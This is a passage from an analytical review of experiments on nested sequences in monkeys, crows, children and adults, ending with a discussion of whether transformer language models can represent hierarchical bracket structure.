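An animal could still produce mirror order without a stack by touching the place with the strongest memory trace, then the next strongest, until none were left. This method works at any length, but it should get less accurate as the traces weaken, and it should sometimes swap places that flashed close together in time. Jiang and colleagues observed both patterns. The method explains the same-order trials less convincingly, because the monkey has to begin with the oldest item. Jiang and colleagues say that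 a single memory store, read in either direction, could handle both tasks. The experiment is good evidence that macaques can reverse a remembered sequence on demand, but much weaker evidence about whether they group its items into units.

Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot (2020), in *Baboons (Papio papio) process a context-free but not a context-sensitive grammar*, tested 14 baboons on mirror order and repetition in the same order, and found that they learned only mirror order. This fits the formal hierarchy of grammars, which places repetition one level above mirror order. It also fits a memory that favours recent items. Human adults did not follow the hierarchy in experiments by Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, where they found cross-serial order (repetition) easier than centre-embedding (mirror order). Malassis and colleagues point out that Jiang's macaques produced both orders, but that nobody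 tested whether they could repeat unpractised sequences.

### The bracket task in four groups

In the bracket task, each item has a different partner, and the subject must put all the items in order. Ferrigno and colleagues gave it to 10 US undergraduates, 37 Tsimane' adults, 50 US children aged three to five, and three rhesus macaques called Beyoncé, Horatio and Coltrane. The Tsimane' adults, who had an average of 4.2 years of village schooling, touched printed cards because earlier research had found that using computers put members of non-industrial societies at a disadvantage.

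The table shows their responses to new combinations of familiar pairs. A subject that knew only to put openers first should score about 50 per cent in the last column.

| Group | Centre-embedded, out of all responses | Centre-embedded, out of centre-embedded plus crossed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 224 of 240 (93%) | 93% or more |
| Tsimane' adults | 157 of 251 (63%) | 157 of 213 (74%) |
| US children | 217 of 500 (43%) | 217 of 301 (72%) |
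| Monkeys, first test | 47 of 180 (26%) | 47 of 97 (48%) |
| Monkeys, after more training | 49 of 200 (25%) | 49 of 68 (72%) |

All three human groups preferred nesting to crossing without any reward for it, but the monkeys at first did not. Poor learning of the training lists can't explain the difference, because the monkeys scored 68 per cent on those lists during the test, while the children scored 60 per cent.

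Ferrigno and colleagues then taught the monkeys two more lists with new brackets, at an average of 1,795 trials per list, and tested them on a new combination. The monkeys now favoured centre-embedding over crossing as strongly as the children did, but their overall rate of centre-embedding did not rise. Instead, crossed orders fell from 28 to about 10 per cent of responses, and many of the remaining responses fitted no obvious pattern.

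The average also obscures a difference between the three monkeys, which arrived at two different solutions after the same kind of training. Horatio produced 26 nested orders and 9 crossed ones, and Beyoncé produced 22 and 6. Coltrane almost never nested. On 33 of 50 trials he finished one pair before starting the other, as a subject would if it had learned only which bracket follows which.

### What the errors suggest

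About half of the monkeys' responses were neither nested nor crossed nor one pair after the other, compared with 25 per cent of children's, 12 per cent of Tsimane' adults' and 3 per cent of US adults'. None of these other orders came up more often than chance, so they look more like slips than another strategy. Ferrigno and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the responses and estimated that at least one slip occurred in 24 per cent of the monkeys' trials, 14 per cent of the children's and 9 per cent of the US adults'.

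The same model estimated that US adults intended to nest 82 per cent of the time, Tsimane' adults 41 per cent, children 27 per cent and monkeys 22 per cent. The uncertainty ranges for children and monkeys overlap almost completely. The estimate for one monkey, Beyoncé, was 48 per cent, higher than for about three-quarters of the children, though its uncertainty range ran from 21 to 70 per cent. These comparisons favour the monkeys, because they use the monkeys' second test, taken after the extra lists, but the people's first.

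Ferrigno and colleagues think memory accounts for part of the gap. Children who could repeat longer strings of digits produced nested sequences more often, and age made little difference. The result comes from about 25 children and its statistical significance is borderline, so it supports their explanation only weakly.

### Could the monkeys have done it by remembering positions?

Several researchers doubted that anyone in the experiment, including the people, needed recursion. In Bower's article *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans*, the cognitive scientist Stanislas Dehaene offers an explanation based on remembered order. Someone who has learned the sequence "{ ( ) }" might start a new list with the familiar bracket "(", put the other pair in the middle because the learned list had a pair there, and end with ")". The result is nested, but the subject can produce it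 by filling four slots, without using recursion.

Claudia Männel and Emiliano Zaccarella, also quoted by Bower, suggest that subjects might have preferred a symmetrical arrangement. This seems less likely for the monkeys, because the brackets stayed in random places on the screen and touching them in a nested order did not produce a symmetrical picture. Any symmetry would have to be in the animal's memory of the sequence, and remembering a sequence that way is close to the ability the explanation is meant to replace.

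A more awkward possibility for Ferrigno and colleagues was that the monkeys touched the opening brackets first and then the bracket they had learned to touch after the last opener. The 30 lists of unfamiliar brackets ruled out that habit. In their first five attempts at each of these lists, the monkeys together produced 135 nested and 109 crossed orders, which is 55 per cent nested and only just distinguishable from an even split. Most of the effect came from Beyoncé, with 34 nested orders out of 50, compared with 45 out of 88 for Horatio and 56 out of 106 for Coltrane.

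Only one of the three monkeys, Beyoncé, did this, and she had a great deal of practice. The animals needed an average of 157 trials to master each of these lists, or about 4,700 trials over the whole series. Beyoncé could also have succeeded by touching the openers first and then the bracket that looked most like the last opener. Ferrigno and colleagues call her performance an existence proof that a monkey can apply a recursive strategy to symbols it has never seen. Her performance shows that a monkey can learn an abstract rule about matching and recency, but two pairs of brackets are too few to distinguish that rule from nesting.

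### Crows with two and three pairs

Liao and colleagues tested two male carrion crows. Unlike the monkeys, the birds had never done a sequencing task, so they first learned to peck photographs of a flower, a car, a tree and a bird in order. They then learned the two bracket lists in an average of eight days each.

On the new combination of inner pairs, the crows produced 80 nested orders and 38 crossed ones in 212 responses. They nested about as often as the children and more often than the monkeys had on their first test, and they did so without the extra training the monkeys received. The combined habit could still explain this result.

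A second experiment trained the crows on the lists < [ ] > and [ ( ) ] and then tested < > together with ( ). The crows nested the pairs on 184 of 253 trials and almost always put < > on the outside. Liao and colleagues took this as a hint that the birds were sensitive to which pair contains which. But the first list had taught the birds to peck "<" first and ">" fourth, and the second had taught them to peck "(" second and ")" third. A crow that remembered those four positions would produce < ( ) > without relating the pairs to each other, and Liao and colleagues accept that they could not exclude this.

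The third experiment is therefore the strongest part of the study. The crows learned two lists of three pairs and then saw mixtures of the two lists. They completed 1,343 test sequences, of which 579 (43 per cent) were fully nested, compared with less than 1 per cent expected from random pecking. Only 14 were crossed.

The mixtures came in two kinds. In "swap" lists, a pair from one training list replaced the pair in the same position in the other, so every bracket kept its old place and a crow could nest correctly by remembering positions. The crows nested on 313 of 482 swap trials (65 per cent). In "joint" lists, two pairs from the same position appeared together, for example both outer pairs and one middle pair, so two brackets had the same remembered place. The crows nested on 266 of 863 joint trials (31 per cent). Liao and colleagues call the joint result compelling evidence of a recursive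 strategy, because remembered positions conflict on these lists and some of the lists contain no pair whose members had been neighbours in training.

The joint result looks less compelling because the crows nested on 31 per cent of joint trials, about as often as they would by remembering positions and guessing when two brackets compete. With outer pairs { } and < > and a middle pair [ ], a crow using this strategy might peck { < [ ] and then have to choose between ">" and "}". It would choose correctly half the time, and the same is true of every other joint list, since only two closing brackets ever compete. If it carries out its plan correctly as often as it does on swap lists, which is 65 per cent of the time, it should nest on half that share of joint trials, or about 32 per cent.

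This bird would hardly ever produce a sequence in which all three pairs cross, but it would produce partly crossed ones such as { < [ ] } >. If Liao and colleagues counted only fully crossed orders as crossed, their low count of 14 doesn't rule out that the birds relied on remembered positions, and the partly crossed orders would be among the more than half of responses that fitted none of their categories. However, they report that a simple ordinal model failed to fit the two birds' responses, which differed from each other, so the match in the totals may be a coincidence. Counting the partly crossed and nested orders on the joint lists would settle whether the birds relied on remembered positions.

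### The associative objection and the replies

Lind and Jon-And summarise and endorse Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot's published critique of the crow study. Rey and Fagot argue that the combined habit explains the two-pair results, because the crows learned from the borders which brackets to leave until later and from training which bracket follows which.

Liao replies that this habit becomes much less plausible with three pairs. That argument succeeds against a crow that knows only which brackets are neighbours, because when both outer pairs appear with a middle pair, the bird has nothing to guide its choice after the last opener. It is weaker against a crow that also remembers roughly where each bracket belongs. Rey and Fagot's account and the calculation above rely on different kinds of memory, but neither requires the bird to treat an inner pair as a unit inside another.

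In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, Rey says that associative learning can probably explain the ability in people as well as in birds. If he is right, the bracket task has not shown hierarchical processing in any species tested. The human data make this possibility hard to dismiss, because adults could also solve the two-pair version by matching the last opener. Evidence that people form units and then use them as parts of larger units would count against Rey's explanation, but the bracket task was not designed to measure this.

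### Predicting a sequence by merging chunks

In *Human and Nonhuman Learning of Hierarchical Structures in a Lindenmayer Grammar*, Tramm and Ferrigno (2025) designed a test that measures learning of hierarchical structure. A Lindenmayer grammar rewrites every symbol in a string at once. In a well-known example, A becomes AB and B becomes A, so a string that starts as A grows to AB, ABA, ABAAB and ABAABABA. If we replace each AB with X and each remaining A with Y, the last string becomes XYXXY. This is the earlier string ABAAB with different letters, so a learner can group X and Y in the same way.

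Grouping helps a learner predict what comes next. In this example, AA is always followed by B, so XX must always be followed by Y, and a learner that has noticed the chunks can apply what it knows about single letters to them. A learner that tracks only letters has to memorise longer and longer strings to predict equally well. Tramm and Ferrigno measure how quickly adults, children and rhesus macaques respond to items shown one at a time, since people and animals react faster to items they expect. Different depths of grouping predict different items, so reaction times can indicate how many levels a subject has built.

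In their preliminary results, published as a conference abstract, people spontaneously merged chunks into several levels, while macaques with similar training predicted items by simpler, linear strategies. Macaques that did not build levels after this much training might still do so after ten times as much, and follow-up experiments will test whether they can learn to do more. The design avoids most of the problems of the bracket task because it has no openers, borders or matching shapes. It is also closer to what a language model does, because the subject only has to predict the next item.

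### Calls and gestures in the wild

Monkeys and apes also produce sequences without any training. In *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a computer program could find trees in these sequences. Such a program, called a dependency parser, links the items of a sequence into a tree, as a grammarian might link "dogs" to "are". For English, researchers can check the program's links against trees that linguists have drawn, but nobody knows the correct tree for a series of chimpanzee calls.

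Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues point out that random guesses get many links right when sequences are short. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, and a tree uses n − 1 of them. A tree picked at random therefore contains any particular link with probability 2/n, so on average it includes that proportion of the correct links. This is all of them with two items, two-thirds with three and a fifth with ten. For recorded sequences of at least two units, random trees would get an average of 79 per cent of the links right in chimpanzee calls and 51 per cent in the calls of geladas, a species of monkey. In human sentences the figure is about 13 per cent.

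They conclude, optimistically, that any decent parser should beat the random one, so its accuracy on primate sequences must be high. But the calculation assumes that every sequence has a correct tree, and high accuracy means very little when few trees are possible. For example, a sequence of two calls has only one possible tree, regardless of what the animal is thinking.

A sequence needs at least four items to nest one pair inside another, as in A₁A₂B₂B₁. In 25 of the 31 primate species that Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues list, the longest recorded call sequence has two or three items. Sequences this short cannot show centre-embedding even if the animals are capable of it, so nearly all the evidence comes from training animals in laboratories.

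### Capacity, training and strategy

The species differ most clearly in the amount of training. Ferrigno's monkeys averaged about 6,300 trials before they began to prefer nesting to crossing, while children who could not get three out of five right after 20 trials on a list left the study. Jiang's macaques needed between 10,000 and 25,000 trials to reach about 60 per cent on four-place sequences. Most of the five- and six-year-olds who tried a very similar task learned both orders from five demonstrations, made few mistakes and transferred the rule at once.

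Counting trials somewhat exaggerates the difference between children and monkeys. A five-year-old has years of experience with speech, songs and games and can recognize a demonstration, whereas a macaque has to infer the task from juice rewards. Still, this seems unlikely to explain a ratio of thousands to one. Malassis and colleagues also suggest that people may be distinguished more by an unusual readiness to learn such patterns than by the capacity for them.

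Jiang and colleagues compare their macaques to ordinary neural networks. In simulations, these networks could eventually learn a recursive grammar, but only from a large and complex training set, while networks built around trees learned much faster. By this comparison, slow learning is a sign that the learner did not start with a preference for hierarchy, but it does not show what the learner has acquired by the end.

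In four-place mirror sequences, the macaques got steadily slower and less accurate with each touch, as if they were working back through a list. The children slowed down and made more mistakes at the third touch and then recovered, which suggests that they had stored two groups of two and had to move from one to the other. The third touch was also harder for them when it was far from the second, or when the path of the second group crossed that of the first. Neither affected the monkeys' performance. In a related study, *Working Memory for Spatial Sequences*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues compared adults, children and macaques. Children and monkeys were both less precise than adults, but only the monkeys concentrated excessively on the first item.

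Grouping places on a screen into twos is much simpler than building a sentence, but the animals did not do it even when they gave the same correct answers. The ability to produce a short nested sequence is therefore probably not unique to people. But nobody has yet shown that a monkey or a crow treats the inner part of such a sequence as a unit, whereas the children did something close to that after five demonstrations.

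## How people process nested sequences

Researchers often assume that people handle centre-embedding with a stack. Ferrigno and colleagues tested that assumption in their 2025 experiment on stacks and queues, using a harder variant of the bracket task. Most adults learned to nest, but they found it more difficult than crossing, and their response times were not consistent with using a stack.

### Learning to nest and to cross

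The 100 participants did the task online. Half had to learn a centre-embedded order and half a cross-serial one. Each trial showed blue and red shapes in random places, and every blue shape also appeared in red. A participant in the centre-embedding group might have to click blue moon, blue crown, red crown, red moon. In the cross-serial group, the order would be blue moon, blue crown, red moon, red crown.

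Participants were not told the rule. They worked out one list by trial and error in an average of 14 attempts and a second list in 6, with no real difference between the groups. They then ordered new sets of shapes without corrections. After the test at each length, they practised that length with corrections before moving on to a longer one. The table shows how often they got a whole sequence right.

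| Test | Centre-embedding group | Cross-serial group | Expected from "blue before red" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar shapes in a new combination | 77% | 91% | 50% |
| Four new shapes | 79% | 86% | 50% |
| Six new shapes | 44% | 76% | 17% |
| Eight new shapes | 55% | 72% | 4% |

The test with six shapes is the most informative, because participants had only practised with four. A rule such as "blue before red, and finish with the shape you started with" is enough for four shapes but not for six. The centre-embedding group's score fell from 79 to 44 per cent, so many of them had probably learned such a rule. But 44 per cent is far more than "blue before red" would produce, so others must have learned to reverse the blue shapes, however many there were.

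When people in the centre-embedding group made mistakes, they often crossed the pairs instead of nesting them. They did this in 16 per cent of their responses to six-shape sequences, while the cross-serial group produced nested orders less than 1 per cent of the time. Repeating an order seems to be a more obvious guess than reversing it.

### Signs of a queue

If people close a nested sequence by searching through a queue, their closing touches should get faster as they go, but if they use a stack, the speed should stay about the same. People do speed up in this way when they recall a list of digits backwards.

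Ferrigno and colleagues found the same pattern. In nested sequences of six shapes, the time between red touches fell by about 137 milliseconds with each touch, compared with about 36 in crossed sequences. With eight shapes, it fell by about 186 and 82 milliseconds respectively. Because the group given crossed sequences also sped up, some of the speed-up must have a cause other than a queue. People may have sped up because fewer red shapes were left to consider. The evidence for a queue is the additional speed-up of roughly 100 milliseconds per touch in nested sequences, which remained when the analysis included only people who got more than 80 per cent of sequences right.

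They also built a Bayesian mixture model, which treats each response as a series of memory operations. Each time people store or retrieve an item, it takes time and they may swap or lose items, so a type of memory that needs more operations should make them slower and less accurate. The model allows for lapses of attention and for participants who know only that blue comes before red. The researchers fitted a stack version and a queue version to the practice trials, including mistakes, and compared them using AIC, a score based on how probable each version makes the data.

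The queue version fitted the centre-embedding group much better, by 2,250 points. The stack version fitted the cross-serial group better, by 791 points, although no theory predicts that people use stacks only for crossed sequences. Ferrigno and colleagues trace this to the pause before the first red touch, which grew with the length of the list. A stack predicts that pause in crossed sequences, because people would have to reverse the stored items first. But the pause also grew in nested sequences, where a stack does not predict it, and before the first blue touch, where neither version does. The researchers suggest that people were scanning the screen. This is plausible, but neither version of the model includes scanning, so the results are stronger evidence against a stack than for a queue.

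According to the queue version, the nested (centre-embedded) order was harder to learn and to carry out than the cross-serial order. The estimated rate of errors from using the wrong rule was 12 per cent in the centre-embedding group and 6 per cent in the cross-serial group. With eight shapes, memory errors were also more common in nested sequences (12 per cent) than in cross-serial ones (8 per cent).

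These results don't match the formal hierarchy of grammars, but that hierarchy ranks patterns by the kind of memory a machine would need, and people may not have that kind of memory. Lacking a built-in stack therefore does not by itself make a transformer less like a person.

People may process sentences in yet another way. Participants in this experiment probably used an explicit rule, such as "reverse the blue order", which people don't do when they talk. Ferrigno and colleagues also cite a reading experiment in which extra clauses between a noun and its verb made people less accurate but did not slow their retrieval of the noun. Readers seem to have retrieved the noun directly instead of searching through a list.

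### Nested rules on an octagon

A person can reverse a list without grouping any of its items. In *The language of geometry*, Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017) looked for evidence of grouping by having people predict the path of a dot that jumped between the corners of an octagon. Each path visited all eight corners and then repeated. After every wrong guess, the program replayed the path from the beginning and showed the correct corner.

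The researchers wrote the paths in a small formal language. The instruction +2 means "move two corners clockwise", and repeating it draws a square. A path of two squares is therefore ((+2)⁴)², with the second square starting one corner further on. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the description's length, and repeating something n times adds an amount proportional to log n. The complexity of a path is the length of its shortest description. It is 5 for a simple trip round the octagon, 8 for the two squares, and 16 for a path with no regularity.

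Complexity predicted errors well in 23 French adults. They guessed wrongly 2.5 per cent of the time on the simple trip, 23.5 per cent on the two squares and 59.5 per cent on irregular paths. Across all the paths, the rank correlation with errors was 0.75 for complexity, 0.60 for a measure based only on how far the dot jumped, and 0.51 for a language without symmetries.

Where people made errors is better evidence of nesting than how many they made. In the two-squares path, a new square starts at the 5th, 9th and 13th points. Errors peaked at these points, mainly because people kept applying +2, the move that had worked within the previous square. They could not have predicted the change at the 5th point, but the peaks shrank as the path went on. People were learning a rule for moving around a square and, more slowly, a rule for where the next square begins.

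New squares are also rarer than steps within a square, so people had less practice with them. In a path made of two crosses, the dot draws one diagonal, then a second to complete the cross, then starts another cross. Second diagonals and new crosses start equally often, which helps to separate the effect of depth from that of practice. French adults made errors on 4 per cent of the steps that completed a cross, 26 per cent of those that began its second diagonal, and 41 per cent of those that began a new cross. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 41 per cent includes the first new cross, which nobody could have predicted, while the 26 per cent leaves out the first second diagonal. Even so, the three error rates fit three levels of nesting. But adults did not always manage three levels. In a path made of two rectangles, they never learned where the next one began.

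Amalric and colleagues gave a shorter version of the task to 20 Munduruku people, 14 teenagers and 6 adults, who live in the Brazilian Amazon and have had little schooling. Their error rate was 27 per cent on the two squares, compared with 78 per cent on irregular paths, so the ability to use nested rules does not require much formal education. French preschoolers did worse, making errors 53 per cent of the time on the two squares. On a path made of two arcs, two-thirds of the children continued along the first arc when the second should have begun. Showing another group of children the whole path twice beforehand did not help.

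The children did learn some second-level rules when the repeated unit was a segment of two points instead of a shape of four. They failed to learn irregular paths of four points, so a four-point unit may have been too long for them to remember. When the researchers fitted their model to the data, they estimated the probability of using nested repetition at 0.14 for the children and 0.54 for the Munduruku group, although a wide range of values fitted the Munduruku data almost as well.

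### Where comprehension breaks down

Most people cannot understand a sentence with two levels of centre-embedding, such as "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", without working it out. *The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on such sentences. People read them aloud with the intonation of a list of random words, struggle to memorise or paraphrase them, and judge them ungrammatical. Researchers have found similar difficulties in languages as different as French, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean. Double centre-embedding is also almost absent from everyday speech.

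Readers can even fail to notice that a verb is missing. "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" has three subjects but only two verbs. In an experiment that Christiansen and Chater describe, people who read sentences like this word by word rated them as better English than versions with all three verbs. A reader with a reliable stack would have found no verb left for "apartment".

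This illusion depends on the language. German and Dutch speakers usually notice the missing verb in their own languages, where verbs often come at the end of a clause, but miss it when reading English. In another experiment, German and Dutch speakers learned sequences of nonsense syllables containing three nested pairs. When the experimenters replaced the middle closing syllable with a wrong one, neither group slowed down. Experience with a particular language thus seems to help people overcome a more general difficulty with sequences.

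German nests some nouns and verbs that Dutch puts in cross-serial order. Native speakers rated how easy such sentences were to understand. Ratings for the two languages were about equal at one level of embedding, but at two levels the German sentences were rated harder. This matches the results with coloured shapes.

### Simple examples first

Learning a nested pattern from examples is hard too, and the order of the examples matters. In *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*, Poletiek, Conway and colleagues (2018) showed 100 people strings of letters built from nested pairs, then asked whether new strings followed the same rules. Participants who saw strings without embedding first, then strings with one level, then two, answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. Those who saw the same strings in random order scored 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Across both groups, accuracy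 was 61 per cent for strings without embedding, 51 per cent at one level and 48 per cent at two.

In that experiment, the simplest strings were also the shortest. Poletiek and colleagues therefore made some of the units two letters long, so that QPWZ was a single pair while CSVK had one pair inside another. In this experiment and a similar one with syllables, people scored an average of 65 per cent if they started with the simplest structures, 56 per cent if they started with the shortest strings, and 49 per cent if they saw a random order. Starting with short strings helps, but starting with simple structures seems to help more. The evidence is weaker for syllables shown one at a time, as in speech, because the differences in that experiment were not statistically significant overall.

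These low scores do not show that people are nearly incapable of learning to nest. The random-order groups also scored about 49 per cent on strings with no embedding, so they had not learned which letters belonged together, which they needed to know before they could nest them. Ferrigno's participants could see which items were paired, because partners had the same shape, and they did far better. Individual scores also varied widely around the averages, and about a fifth of the people who started with simple structures scored above 80 per cent.

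### A recursive capacity or a learned skill

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion might be the only part of the language faculty unique to humans. *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* summarizes their proposal as separating a broad faculty of language, which includes the systems for speech and meaning, from a narrow one consisting of recursion. On this view, people's grammar allows unlimited nesting, but they get lost after two levels because their memory and attention are limited.

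Christiansen and Chater think the narrow language faculty is empty. On their usage-based account, people learn particular constructions from experience and extend them a little, using general abilities for learning sequences. On this account, the limits on nesting come from how people learn and what they have practised, rather than from memory restricting the use of an unlimited grammar.

People's success at untrained depths favours a recursive capacity, or at least a general rule. Some of Ferrigno's participants went from four shapes to six without help. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people predicted a sequence of box locations. After training on three levels, about 40 per cent correctly handled the first four-level sequence they met. Martins, Cook and Villringer also point out in *Recursion beyond language* (2026) that deeper nesting can occur in writing, where memory matters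 less, which is what we would expect if memory limits nesting in speech. None of this shows that the capacity is specific to language. Someone who has worked out "reverse the list" can apply it to a longer list, just as someone who has learned to add can add longer numbers.

Martins and colleagues tested the link with language more directly. One group of adults chose the next image in a fractal, where the same rule adds a new, smaller level at each step. Another group chose the next image in a series that only added elements within existing levels. In some trials, both groups also had to name members of a category, such as fruits, out loud. If recursion in vision relies on the language system, naming should disrupt the fractal task more. But accuracy fell less in the fractal task, from 83 to 75 per cent, than in the other, from 87 to 70 per cent. This is evidence against a recursive mechanism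 specific to language. However, naming lowered accuracy in both tasks, so vision does not seem to work entirely independently either.

The effects of experience favour the usage-based account. Training helps young children and adults understand single relative clauses, and people with more education do better with complex recursive sentences. Christiansen and Chater argue that a fixed memory limit cannot explain why German speakers notice a missing verb in German but not in English. They are right that a fixed limit cannot explain this, but practice might help people use the same memory more efficiently, as it does in mental arithmetic, so a defender of recursive grammar can accept all of these results.

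Their computer simulations are harder to dismiss. A simple recurrent network processes one word at a time and predicts the next, keeping only a fixed-size record of earlier words. It has no stack and no built-in grammar. Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald trained such networks on small artificial languages. Like the German and Dutch speakers, the networks handled nested and crossed sentences about equally well at one level, but did worse with nested sentences at two levels. The networks' predictions also favored sentences with a missing verb over the complete versions, and readers showed the same preference when the researchers later tested them word by word.

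A network trained only to predict words can reproduce human difficulties with nesting and even forecast a new one. This supports the usage-based explanation of why people fail at two levels of nesting, but does not explain how some people go beyond the depths they have practised.

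## Arguments from theory: can a transformer represent nested structure?

Some critics think that a language model cannot represent nested structure, no matter how well it performs in experiments. Linguists usually base this claim on how developers train the models, but the philosopher Colin Klein bases it on how a transformer stores information.

### The argument from training

In 2025 the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that language models can teach linguists something about language. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) replied in *Large language models are not about natural language* that such models are useless for linguistics. They describe the models as probabilistic systems that analyse "flattened" strings of words, and trace them back to 1913, when Andrei Markov analysed how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Human language, on their view,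 depends on a system in the mind that recursively generates the hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They conclude that a language model may resemble the real thing but can never be it "in its current probabilistic form".

Bolhuis and colleagues don't explain why a probabilistic system trained on strings could not contain a hierarchical one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their answer to this and other commentaries, reconstruct the reasoning in four steps and call it the "String Statistics Strawman":

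1. Language is a formal system that builds sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models, like Markov's, learn statistics from surface strings.
3. Linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's work in 1957 that such statistics cannot characterise a system of this kind.
4. Language models therefore do not model language in this sense.

The third step goes back to two sentences from Chomsky. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so he thought any statistical model would have to treat them alike. This is true of a model that only counts word sequences. But a model that has learned to treat "colorless" like "big" and "ideas" like "dogs" can recognise a familiar pattern in the first sentence. This requires word categories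 but not trees.

Chomsky was right that a sentence's probability does not measure its grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald's original article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), gives an example. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Tests that compare "are" with "is" in the same sentence avoid this problem.

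Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. Children learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A probabilistic context-free grammar is both probabilistic and hierarchical, and researchers have written programs that recover hidden trees from plain strings. So even if Bolhuis and colleagues are right about how the models work and how people use language, their conclusion does not follow. This reply shows only that a system trained on strings might represent trees, and whether a transformer can do so depends on its design.

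### Klein's argument from format

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, makes a more specific argument by asking what format a transformer uses. He doesn't dismiss language models for doing "mere" statistics or linear algebra, since someone could equally dismiss people for doing "mere" chemistry. He archived the paper in August 2025 as an unfinished draft but said he still stood by its general argument.

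A format in this sense is a way of organising information, whatever the information is about. Klein identifies formats by what a program can do with them and what stays the same when it does. A set has no order, so a program cannot sort it. A list has a strict order. A tree or graph has more structure than a list. He calls these families sublinear, linear and supralinear, and takes it as established that human language requires a supralinear format. He then asks which family the residual stream belongs to, since this is the running record that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. His argument has five steps:

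1. Without a causal mask, a transformer's operations ignore order. Shuffling the input merely shuffles the output in the same way, a property Klein calls permutation invariance. If the model had no information about positions and continued "cats eat fish and" with "rats", it would continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats" too. Real models avoid this because they also receive position information, but Klein treats that as content, not format. The residual stream is like a bag of Scrabble tiles, even if someone has written numbers on the tiles.
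2. With a causal mask, later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. The first four vectors for "When lions eat humans they get a bad" are the same as those for "When lions eat humans" alone, apart from tiny numerical differences in some implementations. Klein calls this substring invariance. Because it distinguishes earlier from later positions, the format is at least linear.
3. Substring invariance also seems to prevent anything more complex. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". Only the later words show which, but they cannot change the vector at "fish". Klein infers that a masked transformer cannot attach later words to earlier structures, as building a tree requires.
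4. Masked transformers are therefore limited to linear formats, and unmasked ones probably are too, because they work in much the same way.
5. Transformers don't process language as people do. They model a body of text by emulating a simple automaton that could have produced it.

### An incremental parser has the same property

The third step does not follow, because a person reading one word at a time also reaches "To fish" without knowing the words that come next. An incremental parser, a program that builds a tree as the words arrive, could keep both analyses of "fish" open and drop one on reaching "rod" or "giant". It doesn't need to revise its earlier state at "fish", because its latest state contains the revised analysis. In a transformer, the vectors at "rod" and later positions could contain the revised analysis in the same way.

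Klein's own discussion of automata supports this objection. He defines automata broadly enough to include machines with unlimited memory, such as those with a stack, and points out that the sequence of states any automaton goes through has substring invariance. Substring invariance therefore cannot show that a system lacks a stack.

Klein admits that his argument is not "entirely knockdown", because a masked transformer could build a tree if each position held the structure up to that point. He considers this "a tall order" and sees no obvious mechanism for it, since each position might have to hold an arbitrarily complex structure. But attention lets each position retrieve information from earlier ones, so no single position has to hold the whole tree.

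### The order of earlier tokens

Klein also claims that the order in which earlier tokens are stored does not affect a masked transformer, which is "why even masked transformers need a position encoding". Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c to explain why this is true of one layer but not of two.

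Suppose the program supplies no position information, and compare the sequences a b c and b a c. In the first layer, the position of c draws on a, b and c in both sequences, so its vector is the same. But the first position draws only on a in one sequence and only on b in the other, so its vector differs. In the second layer, the position of c draws on these differing vectors, so its own vector can differ too. Two layers together are therefore sensitive to the order of the earlier positions, even though each layer treats them as a set.

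*Position Coupling* (2024) proves that Klein's claim holds for a single layer. A one-layer model without position information must begin its answers to "12+3=" and "21+3=" with the same digit, because the two questions contain the same symbols. Deeper models, such as the 12-layer one in Klein's examples, don't have this problem. In 2019 Irie and colleagues trained models with 12, 24 and 42 layers that performed well without position information, although some later groups found that leaving it out slightly hurt performance.

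This correction is limited, because a list also has an order. To represent a tree rather than a list, a transformer needs a way to find the right earlier item when other items come in between.

### A mechanism for matching brackets

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) described such a mechanism in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, four years before Klein archived his draft. Their transformer needs only two layers to read nested brackets and predict which bracket can come next. The following example uses ( [ ] ) and leaves out their special start and end markers.

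The first layer computes depth, which is the number of openers so far minus the number of closers. One attention head averages +1 for each opener and −1 for each closer, giving equal weight to the current position and every earlier one. This average is the depth divided by the number of symbols so far, so the four symbols give 1/1, 2/2, 1/3 and 0/4. The rest of the layer undoes the division and turns each depth into a direction. If the maximum depth is two, depths 0, 1 and 2 become angles of 0°, about 18° and 45°. Two of these directions match perfectly only when the depths are equal.

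In the second layer, each position looks for the latest opener at its own depth. This is always the innermost bracket that is still open:

| Symbol just read | Depth | Latest opener at this depth | Closer that can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | ( | ) |
| [ | 2 | [ | ] |
| ] | 1 | ( | ) |
| ) | 0 | none | none |

The third row shows why depth matters. After "]", the nearest opener is "[", but its partner has already appeared. A model that always used the nearest opener would predict another "]". Yao and colleagues avoid this mistake by having position i score each position j as follows:

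score(i, j) = 20D²(dᵢ · dⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

Here D is the maximum depth, dᵢ and dⱼ are the depth directions, n is the length of the string, and oⱼ is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. The first term favours positions at the same depth, the second favours recent ones, and the third favours openers. At the third symbol, "(" scores 82.25, "[" scores about 74.05, and "]" scores 80.75. The head takes its information from the highest-scoring position, which is "(".

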